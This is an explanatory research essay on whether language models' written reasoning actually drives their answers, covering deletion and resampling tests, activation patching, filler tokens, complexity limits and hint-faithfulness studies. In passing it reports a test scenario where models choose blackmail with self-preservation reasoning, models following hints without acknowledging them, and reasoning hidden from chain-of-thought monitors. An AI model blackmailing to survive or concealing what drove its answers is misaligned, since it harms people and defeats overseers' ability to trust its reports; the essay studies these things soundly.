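Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. The two main tasks were judging whether a film review is positive or negative and solving mathematics problems from GSM8K. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of deletions changed the answer. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 0.1% on the reviews and 8.8% on the mathematics, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it was 10.8% and 3.6%.

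The review task hardly requires reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus did slightly better on it when they answered directly, and the review stayed in the prompt, so a model could read "very, very slow" and answer without using any of its reasoning sentences. On the mathematics problems, however, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points. When reasoning helps that much and hardly any single sentence is necessary, the sentences are more likely to be redundant than unused. Deleting one sentence could also have little effect if the model copies the answer from another sentence that remains.

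Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*, so a necessity of 0.1% would require about 1,000 routes. But 1/*k* is only an upper limit, and two complete routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as the triangle example shows.

The paper also reports that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depend far more on their reasoning steps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% on both tasks.

 

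The 88% necessity score on the reviews may be inflated. When o4-mini was given a review and one of its own sentences, it recovered its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two labels would recover it about half the time, so most of these runs probably produced no readable answer. If the scoring also counted missing answers as changed ones in the necessity test, it would have raised that score.

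### Resampling a step

Deleting a sentence leaves a gap that the model would never have left. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) instead restart the model from just before the sentence many times, letting it write a new sentence and continue, and compare the outcomes with those that follow the original. The new sentence often repeats the old one, so *Thought Anchors* (2025) recommends counting only replacements that differ in meaning.

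A model may bring an idea back after the sentence expressing it is removed. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to intervene before the idea stays out, and measure the effect in the continuations where it does. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which some models resort to blackmail, using 20 chains of thought from each of four models and 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would probably take for the motive, disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail.

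Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, but the method partly guarantees this, because a continuation in which no such plan reappears will seldom end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. If outcomes stay the same even when the idea never reappears, this is better evidence than an ordinary deletion gives that the sentence didn't influence the outcome, though a different sentence could still be having the same effect.

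### Patching the activations

*Activation patching* replaces a model's internal activations in one run with those from another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a version in which researchers run the model on a problem it solves and on an altered one it fails, then copy an activation from the first run into the second. If this restores the right answer, the activation carried information that the model needed.

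*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses a task in which each patch should produce one specific answer. The prompt lists facts about invented names, such as that Dax's teacher is Wug and Wug's neighbour is Blick, and asks for the neighbour of Dax's teacher. In a second run, the teacher is Zop, whose neighbour is Fep. The researchers copy the activations for "Zop" from the second run into the first, at the place where the model wrote "Wug". If the model then answers "Fep", its answer depended on the name in the written step.

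In Qwen3-4B, patching the name at one layer worked for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position. Editing the written name worked for 88.2%. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. But a patch at one layer leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it, so the patch may understate reliance instead.

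Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, reached a very different verdict on the same model. They replaced activations at the reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning, and measured how much less probable the answer became. They did the same at random other positions as a control. Leaving aside adjustments for very small drops, their index for each layer is:

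index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on average and Qwen3-8B 0.0014, while the highest of 11 models scored 0.123. A model can often answer the test's yes-or-no questions from general knowledge, but it can't know Dax's teacher without looking it up. The test also used only 20 prompts. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, a low score doesn't prove that the model bypassed its reasoning, because attention may already have moved the information to other positions.

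Arithmetic problems give the clearest evidence that a model relies on its written reasoning. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, probes could read the value of A only 18% of the time. During the reasoning this rose to 97% or more, and B became readable before A. Patching the equations the model had written changed the final answer, while patching those in the prompt had little effect. The value of B depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the original in the prompt.

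So the model computed its intermediate results as it wrote them. But the problems were synthetic, and worked examples had shown the model exactly which steps to write. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for tasks simple enough to do without reasoning.

### Whether the edit changes the mechanism

All of these tests put the network in an unusual situation, which may change how it works. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in GPT-OSS 20B. They gave the model additions of three-digit numbers with the working written out, and changed a digit in one step. For the second partial sum, the model's next result followed the changed digit only 21.1% of the time, which suggests it mostly didn't use the written number.

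They then repeated the test but forced the network to use attention patterns from unedited problems, and it followed the changed digit 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns from other edited problems, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so freezing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. The network apparently reads the written number in ordinary use but shifts attention away from it when it appears wrong. Frozen attention is also artificial, and the pattern was weaker at most other steps, but the 21.1% clearly can't be used to measure what happens without an edit.

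Macar and colleagues likewise found that handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had almost no effect on how often it happened, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself sometimes eliminated the blackmail.

Models are nevertheless poor at reporting such edits. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large reasoning models could tell if their reasoning had been altered. They did no better than chance without a warning that it might have been, and only modestly better than chance with one. This makes it less likely that models recognise the experiment and deliberately change their behaviour. It doesn't rule out the shift that Kang and colleagues observed, since a network can give less weight to a number that doesn't add up without reporting the change.

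The kind of edit probably matters too. Editing the text had a weak effect on the additions and a strong effect on the invented names. A false sum conflicts with arithmetic the network can do by itself, while a false name conflicts with only one line of the prompt. Edits may therefore understate a model's reliance on its reasoning most when the model could have answered without the written step.

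## Extra computation that helps without readable reasoning

Changing a step in a chain of thought tests whether its content matters. But every token also adds a forward pass, and this extra computation might improve the answer regardless of the token's content. Researchers test this with *filler tokens*, which contain no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. They put these between the question and the answer, and don't let the model write anything else before answering. If the model then does better than when it answers immediately, the extra tokens have helped, even though they don't show how it reached its answer.

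### How dots can hold a calculation

At each position in a text, attention lets a network use what it has computed for earlier positions, but not for later ones. The network therefore can't use the whole question until it is at or near the question's end. If the answer follows immediately, the network has very few positions in which to work on the complete problem.

A hundred dots add a hundred such positions. At one dot the network might add two numbers from the question, and at another it might recall a fact. In later layers, it can use both results to compute the answer. These results exist only in the network's activations and don't appear in the text.

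The dots add parallel work, but they don't allow longer sequences of dependent steps. The network can use a result from layer 20 only in layer 21 and above, and adding dots doesn't add layers. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each written result re-enters the network at the first layer.

If this account is right, filler should help only when it comes after the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers. The model got 71.8% right without filler, 73.4% with the word "pause" repeated before the question, and 80.7% with the same filler after the question.

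### From no benefit to a large one

The earliest results were negative. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced their chat model's reasoning with dots, up to the length of its longest chain of thought for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tasks, and on some it fell slightly.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether a network could learn to use dots. They trained a small network (four layers, 34 million parameters) to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because under this rule 73 + 27 = 90 and 90 + 10 = 00.

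The network can check all six pairs in the list at once. At each dot, one layer adds the two numbers in a pair, and the next looks for a third number that completes the sum. At the answer position, the network only has to check whether any dot has a match. On lists of 12 numbers, the network reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them.

But it learned this only when half of its training examples had the pair sums written out. Training on dots alone brought no benefit. In nearly all runs, training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, also brought no benefit. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

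Brauer and colleagues recount that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research overturned this view in December 2025 by showing that several recent models benefit from filler without special training. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics problems rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before its answer. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt reports larger gains on questions that require linking facts. The same filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on questions with two links and from 18% to 34% with three. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 17% to 31% with two links, but only from 5% to 7% with three.

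### What DeepSeek V3 computes over the dots

These gains don't reveal what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been through reinforcement learning for long reasoning. They instructed the models to answer immediately and gave them five worked examples containing filler. Accuracy changed as follows:

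| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give one letter of the name of a capital or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

(Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations.)

The equations are the most useful case because the model can't recall any of the intermediate values from its training. In one problem, the prompt states that bec is 50 and defines cad as twice bec minus 21. It also includes variables that play no part, such as aba, which is 93. The question is the value of twice cad minus 29. Worked through, it goes:

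2 × 50 = 100

100 − 21 = 79

2 × 79 = 158

158 − 29 = 129

None of these four values appears in the text before the answer. To find them, Brauer and colleagues used the *logit lens*. The last stage of a network converts an internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to states from earlier layers. They added up the scores across the filler positions and the upper half of the network, after subtracting the average over many problems. The table shows how often each value was among the five highest-scoring numbers when DeepSeek V3 answered correctly:

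| Value | In this problem | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the prompt | 50 | 22% |
| After the first multiplication | 100 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 95% |
| After the second multiplication | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

On all four tasks, Brauer and colleagues had two other language models act as judges, guessing the intermediate values from the 50 highest-scoring tokens without seeing the question or the answer. The better judge had the values among its first two guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model. On the equations, it did no better than reading off the top two numbers, which included the middle variable 82% of the time. When the judges received tokens from a different problem, their accuracy fell to around 1%, so they weren't succeeding by guessing typical values.

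The readings also helped explain some mistakes. When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong sum for two atomic numbers, it had apparently recalled both numbers but failed to add them. Both were still readable at the dots, but their sum was among the top two numbers only 2% of the time, compared with 22% when it answered correctly.

The network may not use every value that can be read from it, so Brauer and colleagues also used activation patching to copy the internal states at the dots from one problem into another. They paired problems whose final question had the same arithmetic but a different value for the middle variable. For example, if cad is 64 in the second problem, its answer is 2 × 64 − 29 = 99. If the dots carry the value of cad, copying those states into the first problem should push its answer from 129 towards 99.

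Across 409 such pairs, the transplant typically raised the other problem's answer from about 236th to 15th among the model's possible next tokens. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the other problem's answer in only 6.4% of pairs, so most of the changes were disruptions rather than swaps. The rise in rank is better evidence than the changed answers, because general disruption would probably not favour that particular number.

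A further test on the atomic numbers showed which filler positions mattered most. Moving the states at all 53 positions raised the other problem's answer by 70 places. Moving the states at the 12 positions where the first atomic number was readable raised it by 65, and moving those at the other 41 raised it by 12. The network had stored this number at particular dots and used it from there.

These tasks suit the logit lens unusually well because each has intermediate values that a single word or number can name. The lens could miss a calculation without such values. Brauer and colleagues also ran most of the internal analyses on compressed versions of the models, although a check on one task with a less compressed version gave similar results.

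It is also unclear how much of this applies to reasoning models while they reason. With written reasoning suppressed, filler raised the reasoning model Kimi K2.5's score on the equations from 31% to 46%. The model improved even when it wrote the filler itself. Nobody has shown that it does the same hidden work while writing ordinary reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value became readable just before the model wrote it, whereas the dots held the values in an order more like that of a single forward pass.

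### Gains without work on the problem

Filler doesn't help every model, and a model that benefits on one task may not benefit on another. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models ten worked examples each and tested them with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. These are some of the results:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
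| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 showed the largest apparent gain on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but this is misleading because the model reasoned openly in about 90% of its responses despite the instruction not to. The researchers discarded those responses, which probably left the easier problems. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, since it got 99.8% of the arithmetic right without filler.

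The choice of filler matters too. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication rose 1.5 points with Fibonacci numbers but fell from 90.6% to zero with a list of animals, because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, some of them in small models. But adding more than 64 copies of a padding token severely lowered accuracy in every model except one. For a given model, one filler token adds about as much computation as another, so the amount of computation can't explain these differences.

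Baherwani and colleagues also tested directly whether the filler was doing work on the question. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplications without worked examples and blocked attention from the filler to everything before it:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Filler that can read the question | 60.9% |
| Filler that cannot read the question | 60.7% |

Nearly all of the gain remained, even though the computation at the filler positions could not have involved the numbers to multiply. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the network distributes its attention, or moved the answer further from the question. The gain was small and the test used one model, but the result shows that a benefit from filler need not come from hidden reasoning.

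It also weakens the earlier evidence from placing filler before the question. Filler there doesn't separate the question from the answer, so it might fail to help even if separation were all that mattered. Brauer and colleagues' transplants are harder to explain by separation, because both problems had the same number of dots in the same places and only the internal states changed. If the dots had only separated the question from the answer, states from another problem should not have favoured that problem's answer.

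### Useful computation and useful text

Comparing three conditions gives a rough division between what the extra computation contributes and what the text adds:

gain from filler = accuracy with filler − accuracy with an immediate answer

further gain from text = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy with filler

Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems gave the opposite result from a second task by Pfau and colleagues, in which a small network had to count how many pairs in a disguised list added up to zero.

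| | Immediate answer | Filler | Written reasoning | Gain from filler | Further gain from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 2023 chat model | 28% | no higher than 28% | 43% | none | at least 15 points |
| Counting pairs, small trained network | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 14.9 points | 1.5 points |

On the algebra problems, the model needed something in the text. On the counting task, dots did almost as well as the written steps, so the accuracy gain from those steps is little evidence that the model needed to read them.

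The division is only approximate. Unfamiliar filler can disrupt a model's performance, which makes the extra computation look less useful than it is. A model that can calculate over dots also may not do so when written reasoning is available, so the second row doesn't prove that the model didn't use its written steps.

Some tests of faithfulness don't separate the two contributions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the filler test that replaces the entire chain of thought with a single ellipsis and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. But like a truncation test, this removes forward passes along with the text. If a model had written a hundred words of irrelevant remarks and used those positions to solve an equation silently, the replacement could change its answer, and the test would count the remarks as faithful reasoning. Boman's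 control, irrelevant text of equal length, would be better, preferably with several kinds of text in case one disrupts the model.

A length penalty as small as L1's wouldn't remove such remarks if they raised accuracy as much as the dots did for DeepSeek V3 on the equations. Wang and Reid's results suggest that such gains are uncommon when a model has already written a fairly full solution. The effect is more likely to matter when the written reasoning is short and the problem contains work the network can do in parallel.

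## Tasks that cannot be done without written steps

Filler gives a network more positions to compute at but no more layers, so it shouldn't help with a problem where each step depends on the result of the previous one. If a model solves such a problem, and a single forward pass is too short to produce the intermediate results, the model must have used the ones it wrote down. This is the strongest case for inferring that reasoning drives an answer. The inference depends on what the network could have done without the text, not on how much computation the text used.

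### Five cups and a recall question

Suppose that five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. A model that has to give the final order could write this:

| Positions swapped | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |

To make the last swap, the model needs only the line above it and the instruction "4 and 5". Each written arrangement is the input to the next step, so a thousand swaps take a thousand easy steps. Without the written lines, the model would have to compute the combined effect of all the swaps internally.

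A network that has learned which country Kyoto is in can retrieve the answer in one pass, because the question requires no intermediate result. A reasoning model might still write several paragraphs about Japanese cities before answering.

### Why a forward pass runs out of steps

In one forward pass, a network with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 layers of work in sequence, however long the prompt is. Each token that the model writes and reads back goes through all 60 layers again, so with *T* written tokens the limit becomes:

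longest sequence of dependent layers = number of layers × (*T* + 1)

For 60 layers and 100 tokens, this is 6,060.

A 60-layer network could track more than 60 swaps if it combined the first and second into one rearrangement while combining the third and fourth at another position, and then combined the results. Eight swaps would take three rounds of this, a thousand would take ten, and a million would take twenty. A fixed number of layers still limits how many swaps the network can track, but that limit may be very high.

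In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to track rearrangements of five items without writing anything. During training, they supplied the correct running result at every position. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

### What the theorems establish

The theorems compare *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models, with circuits made of simple logic gates. A circuit's *depth* is the length of the longest path through it. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a reasonable number of gates, some of which can count. For NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when the network combines swaps in pairs.

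Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written steps add for an input of *n* tokens:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little more, and perhaps nothing more |
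| Proportional to *n* | Any task that updates one of a fixed number of states as it reads, such as the order of five cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results about what transformers can do assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its activations, but the results about what they can't do hold without these assumptions. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve some problems they couldn't solve with fewer.

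*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for networks that round every number to a fixed number of digits. Such a network can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can if it writes *T* steps, but without written steps it is limited to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no counting gates.

The number of cups matters because tracking five is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a circuit of fixed depth could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. A fixed depth is enough for four cups, because the rearrangements of four items break down into parts that only require counting.

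### Whether the conjecture is still open

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, although AI systems have settled several other famous questions about computation in 2026. He et al. listed the question as open in September, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still assumes that they differ. Later in November, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Aaronson described several more results from the same days, none about TC⁰ and NC¹, but he expects a proof that P and NP differ before long, so the question about TC⁰ and NC¹ may not stay open.

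Mathematicians have proved that no AC⁰ circuit can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps, so the written steps are provably necessary under the assumptions of Li and colleagues. It is unclear whether these assumptions fit real models better than those of Merrill and Sabharwal, who let the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that logarithm is only about 20 in base two, and real models store numbers in 16 or 32 bits.

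If the conjecture is false, some fixed-depth network could track five cups for any number of swaps, but existing models might still be unable to. Even if the conjecture is true, the theorems guarantee failure only on sufficiently long inputs, and they don't give the length at which a particular model fails.

### From possible networks to trained models

Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li et al., show what transformers can do with the right parameters. He et al. instead ask what an already trained model can do without its chain of thought. A task's *ceiling* is their term for the best accuracy that fixed-depth circuits can reach on it.

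In their main argument, an experimenter replaces the chain of thought with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. Producing the replacement and then the answer takes a fixed number of passes, which together amount to a circuit of fixed depth, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If the model exceeded the ceiling with its own reasoning, the difference came from the content of the text.

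To test this, the researchers trained four-layer networks to write the running result after each rearrangement, using 60 of the 120 possible orders of five items. The networks answered correctly at every sequence length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the written results, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about what guessing among 60 options would give. In other runs, the researchers continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Those networks got 71–80% right with their text and less than 2% without it.

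He and colleagues also gave the task to open reasoning models as a series of named rotations of an object. With only four rotations, Qwen3-32B got 62% right after reasoning and at most 3% when filler of the same length replaced its reasoning. This gives a lower bound on how many of its correct answers needed the text:

(62 − 3) / 62 ≈ 95%

This bound answers the objection that the argument from training can show only that reasoning helps on average. When a model's accuracy without the content of its reasoning is close to zero, nearly every correct answer it gives with reasoning must have depended on that content.

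However, the theorems don't explain why Qwen3-32B failed. Without its reasoning, it did just as badly on two similar tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, and a deep network could in principle combine four rotations in one pass. Qwen3-32B had presumably never learned to do this, so it needed the written steps, though not every possible transformer would.

The same is true of ordinary mathematics, although nobody knows the limit of what models can solve there without written steps. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52–60 percentage points on a standard set of 500 problems, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on a set of competition problems. Without the reasoning, the four models still solved 13–33% of the standard problems, and the largest model solved the most.

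Models can also fail even when they can write intermediate steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 on long lists of changes to variables. The models did well when each change gave a variable a new value. When the lists included swaps, accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

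### Computation and rationalisation

A chain of thought can serve as *computation*, when later passes depend on the results written in it, or as *rationalisation*, when the model reached the answer some other way and the text only justifies it. The same chain can contain both. The cup arrangements are computation for any model that can't track the swaps internally. The derivation in the triangle problem would be rationalisation if the model had already retrieved 30 from memory.

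Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that sufficiently hard tasks force transformers to reason in text, because the text is their working memory. If so, a monitor that reads the text should see at least part of any difficult plan. The argument is sound for tasks with many dependent steps, but "hard" is a misleading word for them. Tracking a hundred swaps takes many dependent steps, yet a child can do it with a pencil. A question about an obscure fact may defeat most experts and still need no intermediate results. A harmful action that takes little planning may not need written steps either.

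A small student project in 2026 tested whether necessity also protects a model from outside influence. It used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and added a misleading hint to each question, such as a claim to have already worked out the answer. On school mathematics problems, where the models needed to reason, the hint changed 13 of 1,500 answers to the wrong one it suggested. On recall and common-sense questions it changed 752 of 3,600:

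| Model | School mathematics | Recall and common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 2.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0% | 40.8% |

The difference is large, but the need for written steps may not be the cause. A model can check a suggested number by doing the calculation, but the recall questions were multiple choice, so it couldn't check a suggested letter that way. The project lasted five weeks, used one kind of hint and sampled one answer per problem. Its 13 cases were also too few to test whether models are more open about such influences when the reasoning is necessary.

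### What models can do without writing

Whether a model needs to write its steps depends on what it can do in one pass, and models are getting better at working in one pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person typically takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. This horizon has doubled roughly once a year. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in text, found a doubling time of 182 days. Redwood Research attributes the faster growth to written reasoning, which it credits with most of the gains since GPT-4.

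At those rates, the horizon without text would grow about fourfold in two years, and the horizon with text about sixteenfold. Any given task would become less likely to need written steps, but a growing share of the tasks models can do would depend on them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks. Some of the 43 benchmarks also include recall questions, so they measure memory as well as reasoning.

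New designs could weaken the argument faster than better training. A long serial problem needs many passes that build on one another, but the information carried between passes doesn't have to be text. Some experimental models feed back a list of internal numbers instead of a token, which adds sequential steps that nobody can read. He and colleagues show that their limits apply to these models too, so the number of steps must still grow with the input, but they need not appear in a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes that companies report how much sequential work their models can do between readable points. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits this work.

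Other networks carry an internal state from one token to the next. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained several designs on lists of up to 256 changes, including swaps. The best networks that carry a state still worked on lists roughly ten times as long, while ordinary transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the training lengths. If a company adopted such a design, its model could track the cups without writing anything down.

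### Necessary text can be cheap

Suppose that DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, writes 2,000 tokens about which country Kyoto is in. It then tracks five cups through 20 swaps in 200 tokens, and suppose that it can't do this in one pass:

| | Operations used for reasoning | Accuracy without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 2,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10^14 | Unchanged |
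| Cups, 200 tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | Close to guessing |

The reasoning about Kyoto takes ten times as much computation as the reasoning about the cups, but the model doesn't need it. A length penalty would favor dropping the Kyoto reasoning and keeping the reasoning about the cups. L1 subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for each token beyond its target length. At that rate, the 200 tokens about the cups would lower the reward by at most 0.06, while dropping them would lose nearly the whole reward for a correct answer. The 2,000 tokens about Kyoto could lower the reward by up to 0.6 and would add nothing to it.

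## Why reasoning that drives the answer may still be unfaithful

When a model tracks five cups by writing down each arrangement, the text both produces the answer and shows how the model got it. But a text can have either property without the other, so text that drives an answer may not be a true account of how the model reached it.

### Four kinds of reasoning text

| | Gives what determined the answer | Omits or misstates it |
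|---|---|---|
| **Affects the answer** | The cup arrangements | A one-sided argument prompted by a hint |
| **Doesn't affect the answer** | "This is the familiar 5-12-13 triangle" | A calculation written out for a remembered answer |

The cup arrangements are the simplest case. The model uses each line in the way it appears to, and changing a line changes the final order.

Suppose a medical question includes a remark that a professor favours option B. The model writes a one-sided argument that mentions two symptoms that fit B and leaves out one that doesn't, then chooses B. If an experimenter replaced this argument with one for option C, the model would choose C, so the argument does affect the answer. But the model wrote it because of the professor's remark, which the argument never mentions. A reader would conclude that the model chose B because of the symptoms.

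For the other two examples, suppose the network retrieves the answer to the triangle problem, 30 cm, from memory before it writes anything. If it then writes "This is the familiar 5-12-13 triangle, so the perimeter is 30", the sentence is true, but deleting it would not change the answer. If it instead writes out the squares and the square root, the calculation doesn't affect the answer either, and it also misrepresents where the answer came from.

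So text may affect the answer without being a true report, as the professor example shows. The familiar triangle shows that a true report may also have no effect on the answer, though Barez and colleagues would not call such a report faithful.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers usually look for unmentioned influences by adding one to the prompt themselves. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by building sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature affected the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

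Those were ordinary chat models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about the study, they asked the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA with and without a hint pointing to a wrong option. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, a symbol that marked the answers in worked examples, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model appeared to have relied on the hint, another model checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

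Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models, some of them from early 2026. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% for hints that came from unauthorised access, but only 35.5% for hints that claimed the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

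These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model may explain the gap. When he classified the same 10,276 cases by a different method, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The experiments show that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, but a single percentage shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

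### Whether the hint acts through the text

A hint can change an answer by two routes. The network may read it in the prompt while it writes the answer, bypassing the reasoning, or the hint may slant the reasoning, which then changes the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava separated the routes by mixing prompts and texts from different runs. Here is how it works for a hint that favours B, with invented probabilities:

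| Prompt | Reasoning text | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No hint | Written under the hint | 35% |

The direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and the effect through the text is 35 − 10 = 25 points. In the last row the model no longer sees the hint, so the hint can affect the answer only through the text.

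Zaman and Srivastava applied this to three small chat models, using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, part of its influence passed through the reasoning text for every model and task. The direct route was generally stronger when the prompt contained the answer in a metadata tag, while the route through the text was stronger when black squares marked the favoured options.

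They rightly conclude that reasoning that omits a hint need not be a mere rationalisation. But this makes the professor example realistic, because the text affects the answer partly by passing on an influence that a reader can't see.

They also argue that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text could list everything that affected a network's answer. As evidence, they sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose for the other kinds of hint.

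This measure is too generous to support their conclusion. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is:

1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 89%

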